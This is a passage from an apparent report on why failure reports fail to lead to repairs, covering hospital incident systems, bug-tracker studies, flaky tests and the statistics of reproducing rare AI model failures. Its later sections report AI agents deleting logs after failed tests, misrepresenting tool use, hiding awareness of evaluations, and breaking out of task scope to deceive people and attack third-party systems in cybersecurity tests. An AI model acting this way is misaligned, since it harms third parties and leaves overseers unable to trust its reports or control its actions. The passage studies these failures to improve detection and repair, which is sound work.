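But encouraging staff to report more would mostly produce more reports of the kinds of events they already recognise. If staff had reported every event of the kinds they commonly report, the hospitals' capture rate would have risen from 14% to 38%. They probably did not see the remaining 62% as reportable. HHS OIG recommended a list of reportable events to teach staff what to look for, which should help with catheter infections and excess fluid but can't help with failures that nobody has thought to list. In English maternity care, by contrast, a broader framework for responding to incidents has replaced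 a list of events that triggered reviews.

Macrae's argument is more persuasive for new failures than for common ones. Fifty reports can show that a familiar problem is getting worse, but when a problem is new, one report and a conversation with the person who saw it may be more useful than fifty forms. Investigation takes a lot of work, though, and Seferian and colleagues think their own method may suit only a few problems a year in any one place. The practical choice is probably to keep quick records of as many problems as possible, with the original evidence attached, and to investigate a few cases fully, chosen partly because they are unlike anything seen before.

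### Why the losses do not multiply

Multiplying these results gives a meaningless estimate that 2% to 5% of harm events lead to a change, because the figures are shares of different things. The 14% is the share of harm events that hospitals capture, the 32% to 65% is the share of reports, including reports of near misses, that contain something actionable, and the half is the share of hospitals that act on such reports. HHS OIG's figure of five changes from 293 events, or 1.7%, is sound for its sample because the office followed the same events all the way through.

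Even when reporting and repair rates cover the same kinds of failure, they cannot be combined if they come from different hospitals, because reported failures are not a random sample of all failures. Suppose a hospital has 100 familiar failures and 100 unfamiliar ones. Staff report 60 of the familiar failures and 10 of the unfamiliar ones, for an overall reporting rate of 35%. Managers then repair half of the reported familiar failures and a tenth of the reported unfamiliar ones, making 31 repairs, or 15.5% of all 200 failures. At a second hospital, managers repair each kind at the same rate, but half of the reports concern unfamiliar failures, so they repair 30% of reported failures overall. Multiplying the first hospital's 35% reporting rate by the second hospital's 30% repair rate gives 10.5%, which is about a third too low for the first hospital.

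The correct total of 15.5% is not much use either, because it doesn't show that managers repair 30% of the familiar failures and 1% of the unfamiliar ones. To detect such a gap in real records, researchers would have to note how familiar each failure was at the start and then follow it to the end. HHS OIG did follow its events to the end, but five changes are too few to compare kinds of events.

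## What software bug records show

The US hospital inspectors had 293 events to follow from start to finish. Software projects routinely record what happens to each reported bug, because their engineers work from a *bug tracker*, a shared database with a page for every report and a dated entry for every change to it. Many open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve, also publish their trackers, so researchers can follow hundreds of thousands of reports.

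### The life of a bug report

Eclipse, a set of tools for programmers, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, track bugs in a system called Bugzilla. A new report waits until a manager or developer reads it and assigns it to someone. That person eventually marks it "resolved" with a reason such as fixed, duplicate, invalid, won't fix, or "works for me", which means the developer could not reproduce the bug. A colleague may then verify the fix before the report closes, and developers can reopen it if the bug comes back.

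A bug report can be marked as resolved without the bug being repaired. *Improving Bug Triage with Bug Tossing Graphs* (Jeong, Kim and Zimmermann, 2009) describes an Eclipse report that a developer received in October 2001 and marked as resolved in May 2002, with the reason "later". That September, a colleague set its status back to "new" and assigned it to a second developer, who resolved it in April 2004. A count of resolved reports in the summer of 2002 would have included it, although the first developer had only postponed the work.

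The same researchers measured how long reports waited, using 145,000 from Eclipse and 300,000 from Mozilla. On average, a new report waited 17 days at Eclipse and 26 at Mozilla before anyone acted on it. Assigning it to a developer took another 24 days at Eclipse and 161 at Mozilla. About 61% of the Eclipse reports and 39% of the Mozilla reports were ever assigned. Many of the others were probably duplicates or mistakes, so these percentages don't show how many valid reports were dropped.

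### What developers need and what reporters send

Bettenburg, Just and colleagues (2008), in *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, surveyed experienced developers and reporters at Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla and received usable answers from 130 developers and 215 reporters. Both groups saw a list of 16 items a report can contain. Developers ticked the items they had used, then chose up to three that had helped most. Reporters ticked the items they had supplied, then chose up to three that were hardest to supply.

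| Item | Developers who found it most helpful, among those who had used it | Reporters who found it hardest to supply, among those who had supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce the bug | 83% | 51% |
| Stack trace (what the program was doing when it failed) | 57% | 24% |
| Test case (a small example that triggers the bug) | 51% | 75% |
| Observed behaviour | 33% | 2% |
| Version | 12% | 1% |
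| Severity | 0% | 5% |

Bettenburg and colleagues then ranked the items by how much they helped developers and by how often reporters supplied them. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.035, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One developer wrote that the biggest causes of delay were "not wrong information, but absent information". Yet reporters' guesses about what developers needed closely matched the developers' answers (0.839), so reporters knew what to send but often could not produce it. A tool that records the evidence automatically should therefore help more than extra instructions on the form.

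These reporters had each filed at least 25 reports, so ordinary users probably do worse. The evaluator in the deleted-log example was better off than either group because she had all 400 transcripts, but the form accepted only one. The same mismatch between what a form collects and what the repairer needs should occur with model failures in much the same way.

"Steps to reproduce" are less useful for model failures than for software bugs, because a developer who follows the right steps will see most software bugs. Someone who follows the evaluator's steps exactly will see a deleted log only about once in 133 runs, so the steps are of little use without the number of runs and the number of failures. The version number, which ranked low for software bugs, may matter more for models. A software bug usually survives into the next version unless someone changes the code around it, but retraining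 can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended.

In a sample of 150,000 reports from the same three projects, reports with stack traces were significantly more likely to end in a fix. This doesn't prove that attaching a trace gets a bug fixed. Programs mostly produce traces when they crash, and developers may fix crashes more often because crashes are serious, or because the bugs that cause them are easy to locate even without a trace.

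### Passing a bug from one developer to another

Jeong and colleagues also counted how often bug reports were reassigned, which they call *tossing*. Among reports with verified fixes, 44% at Eclipse and 37% at Mozilla were tossed at least once, and they put the average toss at about 50 days.

The fifty days between one assignment and the next include any work the first developer did before passing the bug on, so not all of that time is necessarily delay caused by the handoff. Some tosses may also have had nothing to do with finding the right person. When the researchers showed their charts to Eclipse's developers, Martin Oberhuber replied in the Eclipse mailing-list thread *Bug Tossing Graphs* (2009) that several people on the charts had retired. Many tosses might just be those people giving up all their bugs on a single day.

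To learn why bugs change hands, Guo and Zimmermann (2011), in *Not My Bug!*, studied the whole bug database for Microsoft's Windows Vista and asked 1,773 employees, of whom 358 replied. The typical report had two reassignments, and 90% had five or fewer. The replies gave five reasons:

- People were looking for the root cause.
- Nobody knew which team owned the faulty part.
- The report was too poor to act on.
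- Teams disagreed about the proper fix.
- Someone was evening out the workload, or appearing to.

Looking for the cause was the most common reason for reassigning a bug report. One respondent described a user who clicks a button and sees a crash. The report goes to the button's owner, though the crash may come from a layer of software far beneath the button. Model failures should produce this problem at least as often, because many parts of a system can cause one.

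Unclear ownership led to what employees called "bug pong", in which two teams sent a report back and forth. In one case a report went from A to B to C, who returned it to B with the message "Dunno who gets this one, but it's not me." B then found D, who fixed the bug in two weeks. One respondent said some teams play bug pong on purpose, to put off the work until someone important demands a fix. But most respondents to a later survey thought it was uncommon, and on average they judged only 17.6% of reassignments harmful.

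In the Vista records, a reassigned bug's chance of being fixed varied with when it came back to an earlier assignee, whereas Williamson's formula would count every reassignment as a loss. If the first two people passed a bug back and forth at the start, its chance of being fixed was 11% above the average for bugs that returned to an earlier assignee. If the return came at the end, the chance was 4% below that average. Employees explained that an early return usually means a developer has asked the tester for details and got them, while late returns tend to mean that people are arguing about whether to fix the bug. In that case, reluctance to fix the bug probably causes both the passing back and forth and the failure to fix it.

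The number of handoffs is also a poor measure of neglect because serious bugs get more attention and so pass through more hands, while minor ones may sit untouched in one person's queue. Guo and Zimmermann found that an increase in a bug's severity rating was one of the strongest predictors of more than five reassignments, multiplying the odds by about 3.7. Hard bugs may also need more people and more time no matter who handles them, so even a strong link between reassignment and delay would not prove that reassigning causes delay.

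The retired developers who distort the Eclipse figures could also help researchers test whether handoffs delay fixes. When a developer leaves, other people take over their bugs, whether hard or easy. Researchers could compare those bugs with others of the same age and severity whose developers stayed. If the inherited bugs took longer to fix, the handoff would be a likelier cause than the difficulty of the bugs, although developers who are about to leave may also have neglected their bugs.

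### Reputation and distance

*Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed* (Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2010), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, covered Windows Vista and Windows 7. A bug was more likely to get fixed if its reporter had a good reputation, and if the people handling it were on the same team or worked near each other. In the Vista data, the odds of more than five reassignments were about 40% lower when the reporter and the first assignee had the same manager, and about 23% lower when they worked in the same building.

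Colleagues on one team tend to report bugs in parts of the program they both know, and those bugs may be easier to assign correctly, so the records don't establish that AI developers should put evaluators and training engineers on one team. Guo and Zimmermann attribute the advantage of sharing a team to face-to-face conversation, which is plausible given how much the nurses in the SAFE Loop pilot left for their interviews. If Guo and Zimmermann are right, a developer could get much of the benefit by having separate teams talk to each other, while keeping the evaluators independent.

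Reputation is harder to interpret because of how the researchers measured it:

reputation = earlier reports that led to a fix / (earlier reports + 1)

A reporter with 80 fixes from 100 reports scores 0.79, and one with a single fix from a single report scores 0.5. A high score may mean that the person writes clear reports, picks bugs that are easy to fix, or has friends among the developers. It may also directly influence whoever reads the report. A developer told Bettenburg and colleagues that well-known reporters get more attention even when their reports are vague, and that people spend longer trying to reproduce the problems they report. An experiment could separate these explanations by hiding the reporter's name from half of the triagers.

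Although this has not been tested, scoring people on their past reports may penalize those who look for rare failures. Suppose an evaluator files 20 reports, all correct, and engineers close 16 of them because they can't reproduce the failure. Her score is 4/21, or 0.19. If engineers use that score to decide how hard to try next time, they will reproduce even fewer of her findings, and her score will fall further. This applies to both software and model failures.

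### Closed as "not reproducible"

*Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports* (Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah, 2014) examined 188,319 reports from five open-source projects and one company that makes mobile apps. Developers had closed 32,124 of them, or 17%, as not reproducible at least once. Firefox for desktop computers, where the rate was 28%, accounted for more than half of these reports. Without Firefox, the overall rate falls to 11%. The company's rate was 4%.

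The researchers read 1,643 of these reports to find out why nobody could reproduce the bug:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Another fix had already removed the bug, or seemed to have | 45% |
| The developer's computer, settings or network differed from the reporter's | 24% |
| The report gave too little information | 14% |
| The program was working as designed, and the reporter expected something else | 12% |
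| The bug appeared only intermittently | 3% |
| Other, such as a reporter's mistake | 2% |

The shares are rough, because the company supplied 643 of the reports in this sample but only 2% of all closures. The 3% for intermittent bugs is probably too low, because a developer who tries the steps once, sees nothing and writes "works for me" leaves no sign that the bug was intermittent.

Developers later marked only 3% of the not-reproducible reports as fixed. The researchers read 120 of those fixed reports and found that in about two-thirds, someone had reproduced the bug and changed the code. So about 2% of the not-reproducible reports eventually led to a repair of their own. This is only a minimum for the share that described real bugs, because the largest group in the table consists of real bugs that somebody had already fixed, and nobody knows how many of the others would have turned out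 to be real if developers had kept looking.

Some reports were closed without anyone trying to reproduce the bug. Firefox's tracker posted an automatic message on reports that had gone a long time without comments. The message stated that a bug no second user had confirmed within three months was very unlikely to lead to a fix, and that the report would close as not reproducible in two weeks unless someone changed it. This rule is a reasonable way to clear a long queue of common bugs, but it can also close reports of bugs just because they are rare. If other users report a bug once a year on average, there is a 78% chance that none will do so in any given three months.

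Wrongly closing a bug report can cause harm. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues describe a person who told Facebook about a flaw that let anyone post on other users' walls. Facebook's engineers replied that they could not act on a report without enough detail to reproduce the problem. The person then exposed the flaw publicly.

The company's developers closed far fewer reports this way and later fixed 17% of those they had closed, compared with 1% at Firefox. The researchers suggest that a business has more at stake and spends more time on difficult bugs. The company's testers also filed many of the reports, and developers may have found it easier to question a colleague than a stranger online. An AI developer with its own evaluators has a similar advantage if its engineers question them about their reports.

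The most common reason for these closures depends on software behaving the same way each time it runs. If a bug appeared every time and stopped after a related patch, a developer can reasonably infer that the patch removed it. But when a model stops deleting logs after a new training run, there may be no specific change that explains it, and the behaviour may only have become rarer.

### Real faults among flaky tests

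Software engineers have a closer equivalent to the deleted log. A *flaky test* is an automated check that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same version of a program. Most of these failures are false alarms with causes such as a slow computer, and engineers learn to ignore them.

Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, has about 200,000 tests. When one fails, the system reruns it up to five times. If any rerun passes, the system labels the test flaky and lets the new version through. If they all fail, it blocks the version and developers investigate. For *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023), Haben, Habchi and colleagues collected the results for 10,000 versions over nine months and found 107 flaky failures for every failure that counted as a real fault.

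Reruns take a lot of computing time, so researchers have built programs that predict flakiness from the words in a test's code. Haben and colleagues tried this method on Chromium's records. Its flaky labels were right 99.2% of the time, but flaky failures were so common in these data that labeling every failure flaky would have been right 98.9% of the time. The method also labeled 1,768 of the 2,320 real faults (76%) as flaky.

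The researchers then trained the program on individual failures instead of on tests, and after that added how long each test ran and how often it had been flaky before. The counts for these two versions follow from the rates they report:

| Version of the program | Real faults it called flaky, out of 2,320 | Flaky failures it called real, out of 217,503 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on tests | 1,768 | 2,435 |
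| Trained on failures | about 470 | about 18,900 |
| Trained on failures, with running time and history | about 980 | about 2,800 |

With better evidence, the last program misses far fewer faults than the first for little extra work. Missing even fewer would mean investigating thousands more false alarms. Chromium did not use any of these programs, and the missed faults come from a simulation. But a person who ignores tests that have been flaky before would make similar mistakes, because in 73% of the versions with a real fault, every test that detected it had been flaky in some other version.

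Chromium's definition of a real fault excludes rare failures, however serious, and those matter most here. If a fault makes a test fail half the time, the test will pass at least one of five reruns 97% of the time, and the system will then label the failure flaky. A failure as rare as the deleted log would almost never recur in all five reruns.

Interviews with developers suggest that this happens in practice. In *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021), one participant described intermittent test failures caused by memory problems that later surfaced at the customer's site. Others described features that were themselves unpredictable, but their teams blamed the tests, ignored the failures and shipped the features to users. The researchers also say that the more flaky tests a team has, the more likely its developers are to overlook a real intermittent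 failure. This effect is probably strong among engineers at AI companies, because they expect a model's output to vary from run to run.

### More reports than people can check

All these records come from a time when writing a convincing bug report took effort. Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, and his *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describes what happened there when that effort was no longer needed. At first AI tools produced confident, polite reports about security flaws that did not exist. One cited a function that was not in the code and included an invented record of the crash. In February 2026 curl ended its *bug bounty*, which paid people for reporting security flaws.

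The reports came back, and this time most were good. Stenberg now considers AI great at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether a bug is a security problem. Different people run the same tools, so duplicates are common. Each report takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. Confirmed problems are usually quick to fix, so curl's shortage is in triage capacity.

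Receiving more reports can reduce the number of real bugs a team finds, even if the reports contain more real bugs. Suppose a team can check 20 reports a week. It used to receive 20, five of them real, and found all five. It now receives 200, 20 of them real. If it picks 20 at random, it will find two real bugs on average. The team can do better by choosing well, but the quickest ways to choose are by the reporter's reputation and by how familiar the problem looks, and both make it more likely to skip a new kind of failure reported by someone unknown.

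Other open-source projects share curl's problem. A Linux Foundation survey found that poor AI-written submissions hit the largest projects hardest, and that maintainers of those projects now rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). Many projects also lack reliable funding for maintenance (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*).

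AI can write both bug reports and patches, but someone has to check both. Keith Hoodlet and his co-authors tested AI-written patches meant to fix security flaws, and Bressers (2026) named a podcast episode after the result, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. A failed patch is worse than no patch if it leads someone to close the report.

Another approach is to filter findings before they reach the maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. This saves the maintainers a lot of work but adds a triage stage that can drop real findings, and the final number of reports doesn't show how many of those were dropped.

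The software company Elastic received over 1,390 bug bounty reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, and each takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes the AI system it uses to filter them. The system analyses each report, has a separate AI reviewer challenge the analysis, and tries to reproduce the more promising claims, succeeding about half the time. A person still makes the final decision. The system's worst fault was adopting the reporter's framing, as human triagers also did. Early versions did this in over 30% of analyses.

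Elastic improved accuracy most by giving the system the rate at which people had accepted each category of report in the past. Categories with low acceptance rates then need stronger evidence. If the past rate is 5%, the evidence has to be 19 times more likely under a real flaw than under a false alarm just to make the two equally probable. At 50%, any evidence in favour makes a real flaw the more probable explanation. This makes sense for familiar flaws, but a new kind of failure filed under the nearest old category will be held to that category's standard of proof.

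The system agreed with people's past decisions on 85% of 764 reports. As with automatic severity ratings, some of that agreement may be shared mistakes. An AI developer that trains its monitors on old triage decisions could drop new failures faster and more consistently than its staff did.

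## How hard model failures are to reproduce

A repair team can run the reported prompt on the reported model and not see the failure, even though nobody has fixed it. The transcript proves that the failure happened once, but engineers reproduce it to find out what triggers it, how often it occurs and whether a repair has worked.

### Chance and rounding

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the draw departs from the most probable token. An agent makes thousands of these draws in a long task, and one unusual draw early on can change everything after it.

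An engineer who wants a stable result may set the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. This can hide a rare failure completely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. At temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. At temperature 1, with 10,000 answers drawn per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. An AI judge decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes could account for some of the increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of the requests.

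A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at zero temperature. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a Qwen model gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

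A model can give different answers to the same prompt because of rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles several users' requests together, and how many it handles at once affects the order of the additions. The answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, the fixed order took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the ordinary software.

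That slowdown keeps the method out of most everyday use. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), making just one of 11 simultaneous requests repeatable cut the server's output by 56%. Developers do use the method for debugging, as DeepSeek does with its V4 model, according to *CoRun* (2026). But *DiFR* (2025) notes that the results match only while the model, the serving software and the hardware all stay the same. A repair team could replay one of the deleted-log runs exactly if the evaluator had used this mode from the start and saved the random seed, the number that determines the draws. The replay would help explain that run but would not show how often the failure happens.

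### Differences between the two setups

Repair teams may also be running a different model from the one the finder tested, because cloud providers may silently put a new version behind an unchanged model name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns. Angell and colleagues found that innocuous rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a triager who paraphrases a prompt to save space may make the failure a hundred times rarer.

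Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) shows how much reproducing a failure can depend on the software around the model. Users complained that the company's coding agent had got worse, but at first the company could not reproduce the problem through staff's own use or its evaluations. One cause was a line in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that limited the length of its answers. Weeks of testing had found no harm from this line, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation. Another cause was a bug that made the software discard the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. A tester using fresh sessions would never have seen it. An unrelated change to the display also suppressed the bug in most sessions, and finding the cause took more than a week.

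Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that behaved differently depending on whether debugging tools were on. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where it occurred. The company could not reproduce the bug on Claude Sonnet 4, but reversed the change linked to it there anyway as a precaution. That was easy to justify because reversing the change had little downside, but a team would want much stronger evidence before retraining a model.

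These were faults in the software around the model, but a mismatch between setups can also hide misbehaviour by the model itself. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how often OpenAI's models would misbehave after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new one write the next reply. For GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

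To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations. The model and the conversations now matched those in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the rerun environment or from chance. That gap explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the gap arose mostly because they generated the replies with different software from the software serving users. They have since fixed this.

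Agents are harder to rerun because their tools depend on files and services that keep changing. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, then had a judge model try to pick the real continuation from a pair. At first the judge picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulating model had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. Rates of misbehaviour in the simulations also came close to those in real use.

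A transcript's length can matter as much as its contents. While investigating break-ins that its models carried out during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic replayed part of a long transcript with an added reminder to stay within the task's scope. Claude Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came last in the transcript, but only 40% of the time when three more turns followed it. An engineer who reduces a ten-hour session to a single prompt may therefore remove what made the model misbehave.

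### Models that recognise a test

A shortened example may also look more like a test. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because someone is checking. It may also behave worse because it expects no real consequences, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every standard evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It recognized most of the evaluation records by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

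Engineers can't rely on the model to mention that it suspects it is being tested. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. A small example that triggers the bug is among the most useful things a reporter can send for ordinary software, but for a model it is safer to send the full original conversation as well.

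### How many reruns it takes

Suppose the engineer's setup matches the evaluator's in every way that matters, and each run has the same independent probability p of failing. The chance that n runs all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing the failure at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The agent deleted the log in three of 400 runs, so p is 0.0075. The table shows what different numbers of clean runs would mean.

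| Clean reruns | Chance of this result if the failure persists at 3 in 400 | Probability that it persists, for someone who began at 50% | Highest failure rate still consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86% | 46% | 14% |
| 50 | 69% | 41% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 47% | 32% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 22% | 18% | 1.5% |
| 398 | 5% | 5% | 0.75% |

The engineer who closed the case after 20 clean runs had almost no evidence that the failure was gone. If he began by thinking it equally likely that the failure was gone or still occurring at its old rate, the runs should have lowered his estimate that it persisted from 50% to 46%. Fifty clean runs would have lowered it to only 41%. If the failure did persist at its old rate, he would have needed 398 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it again.

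The last column gives the highest failure rate p that would still produce n clean runs at least 5% of the time, and it does not depend on the evaluator's count. This p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: after zero failures in n runs, the true rate is probably below 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Zero failures in 20 runs is therefore consistent with a failure rate far higher than the one the evaluator reported.

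Her estimate of 0.75% is uncertain too, because it rests on three cases. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15% to 2.2%. A 95% chance of seeing the failure again would take about 140 reruns at the top of that range and about 1,900 at the bottom. When people report only the failures they happen to see, the true rate is more likely to be below the reported rate than above it. Suppose a model has 20 different faults that each appear once in 1,000 runs. An evaluator who does 400 runs will see about a third of them, and each fault they see will appear at least 2.5 times as common as it is.

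This uncertainty makes repairs hard to verify. Suppose the model failed three times in the first 400 runs, and after the engineer changes it, it gets through another 400 without failing. If the change had done nothing, all three failures would still happen in the first 400 runs about one time in eight. The clean runs are encouraging, but a team that wants to be confident in the repair needs more of them or a better test.

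The evaluator had noticed that the agent left the logs alone when the tests passed, which could provide a better way to reproduce the failure. If the tests failed in 12 of her 400 runs, the agent deleted the log in three of those 12, or 25%. An engineer who made a test fail every time would then need only 11 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a deletion. Three in 12 is a rough estimate, but even at the bottom of its 95% range (5.5%), 54 runs would be enough. Knowing about this pattern could have saved the engineer hundreds of runs. Forcing a test to fail might make the task look artificial, though, so the engineer should break the program in a realistic way.

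### Forecasting failures that are too rare to sample

A failure rate of 0.75% would produce about 7,500 deleted logs in a million similar tasks. Much rarer failures can also matter at that scale, and developers can't find them all by testing. As Williams and colleagues point out, a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%.

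Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from small samples. Some prompts cause a failure much more often than others, so they gave each prompt its own failure probability. If one answer is drawn for each of n prompts, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This formula reduces to the earlier one when every p is the same. A few prompts often account for most of the risk, so the researchers concentrated on those. They converted each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and found that the highest score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fitted a line to the ten riskiest prompts in a small sample and extended it. In effect, they used the rise in score from the worst prompt in 100 to the worst in 1,000 to predict the score of the worst in 100,000.

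Of the forecasts about dangerous information that used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a failure will probably appear after release, but too rough to show whether a repair has halved its rate. Each forecast also relies on a line fitted to ten points, so it depends heavily on which prompts happen to be in the sample. The tests covered sets of prompts at most a thousand times larger than the sample, and did not cover users asking for new kinds of things. The tests of misaligned actions used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from an agent working through a folder of files.

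Newer methods are meant to measure rare failures with fewer runs. Angell and colleagues sampled answers from a version of the model altered to fail more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) addresses the same problem for agents.

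*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) breaks a rare event into stages that are each common enough to observe, and multiplies their probabilities. In the deleted-log example, if tests fail in 3% of runs and the agent deletes the log in 25% of those, the overall rate is 0.03 × 0.25, or 0.75%. These methods all require someone to have defined the failure well enough to recognise it, so they are more useful for following up a finding than for discovering one.

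### Anthropic's simulated replications

The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened during runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each, so 50 full reruns would take at least 500 hours of model time. Anthropic used two substitutes that needed less model time. It replayed the saved transcripts from chosen points and built simulated exercises that began from scratch.

The replays showed that the original transcript could make a model look safer than it was. One research model had recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. The original stop may have been luck, although the model might have stopped in more of the replays after the ten-action limit. A triager who read only the original transcript would reasonably have counted the stop in the model's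 favour.

In the simulated exercises, an AI "auditor" simulated the model's environment and set a task that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, did so in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic reports 150 runs, apparently for each model. If so, the newer models clearly did better than Mythos 5, but the difference between the two newer models could easily be chance.

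Anthropic had several reasons to doubt how far these rates apply outside the simulation. The auditor tried to get the models to misbehave, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often real users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits. The rates also depend on how Anthropic built the auditor.

The models' beliefs also make the results hard to interpret. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way, and it was right. During the real incident, Mythos 5 also called its surroundings a simulation, but it was wrong and had strong evidence against it. The newer models' results of 31% and 33% could therefore mean that they would harm real systems after wrongly convincing themselves that the systems were simulated, or that they can recognise a simulation and act more freely there. Better-disguised simulations might help distinguish these explanations,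 but Anthropic says it is difficult to build one realistic enough. Running the test on real systems would risk harming them.

Anthropic also built a simplified version of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. Without that comparison, the production models' result might have meant only that the simulation couldn't produce the behaviour. The margin of error for the 38% is roughly 26% to 52%, which suggests about 50 runs. If each production model had as many, its true rate could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three.

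### What a rare finding has to include

For the deleted log, the evaluator could have made the failure testable by handing over:

- the exact model version, system prompt, temperature and other settings, and the serving software and hardware if she knew them
- the full transcripts of the three bad runs, including every tool response, and a sample of the ordinary ones
- a copy of the files as they stood before each run, and just before each deletion
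- the count of three in 400, with the rule she used to decide what counted as a deletion
- the conditions that seemed to matter, above all that a test had failed
- any sign that the model suspected a test

The copies made just before each deletion would let the engineer start from that point instead of repeating the whole task. If the agent usually goes on to delete the log, he can study the decision in a few dozen short runs. But these runs only show how likely the agent is to delete the log once it has reached that point, so he still needs the original count to know how often it gets there.

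He should also run the old model version before the new one. If the old version never deletes a log in his setup, he has probably failed to recreate the conditions, and clean runs on the new version can't show that the failure is gone. The rule of three also applies only to the setup that produced the clean runs, so ten thousand clean runs without the failing test would provide little evidence about what the agent does when a test fails.

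No developer can do 400 reruns for every report, and many reports don't justify that many. A team can reasonably stop after 20 if the failure is minor or the runs are expensive. It should record "0 of 20 on the current version, rate probably below 14%" instead of "cannot reproduce", so that someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk can decide whether to close the case. It should also keep the transcripts, so that the next person who sees a deleted log has something to compare it with.

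## Reports that reach AI developers from outside

Customers and independent researchers often can't look up the model version, system prompt and settings behind a failure, as an evaluator inside the company can, and they have no engineer to call. They usually have to report the failure through a web form designed for the kinds of failure the developer chose in advance.

### What the forms ask for

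For their comparison of twelve reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, nine of whom worked for AI companies. Four of the systems belong to AI developers. Most of the others belong to security bodies, which pass reports on to the companies affected, or to public databases of AI failures. Seven of the twelve show the range:

| System | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Shares reports with other organisations |
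|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google (AI reward programme) | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI (content form) | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
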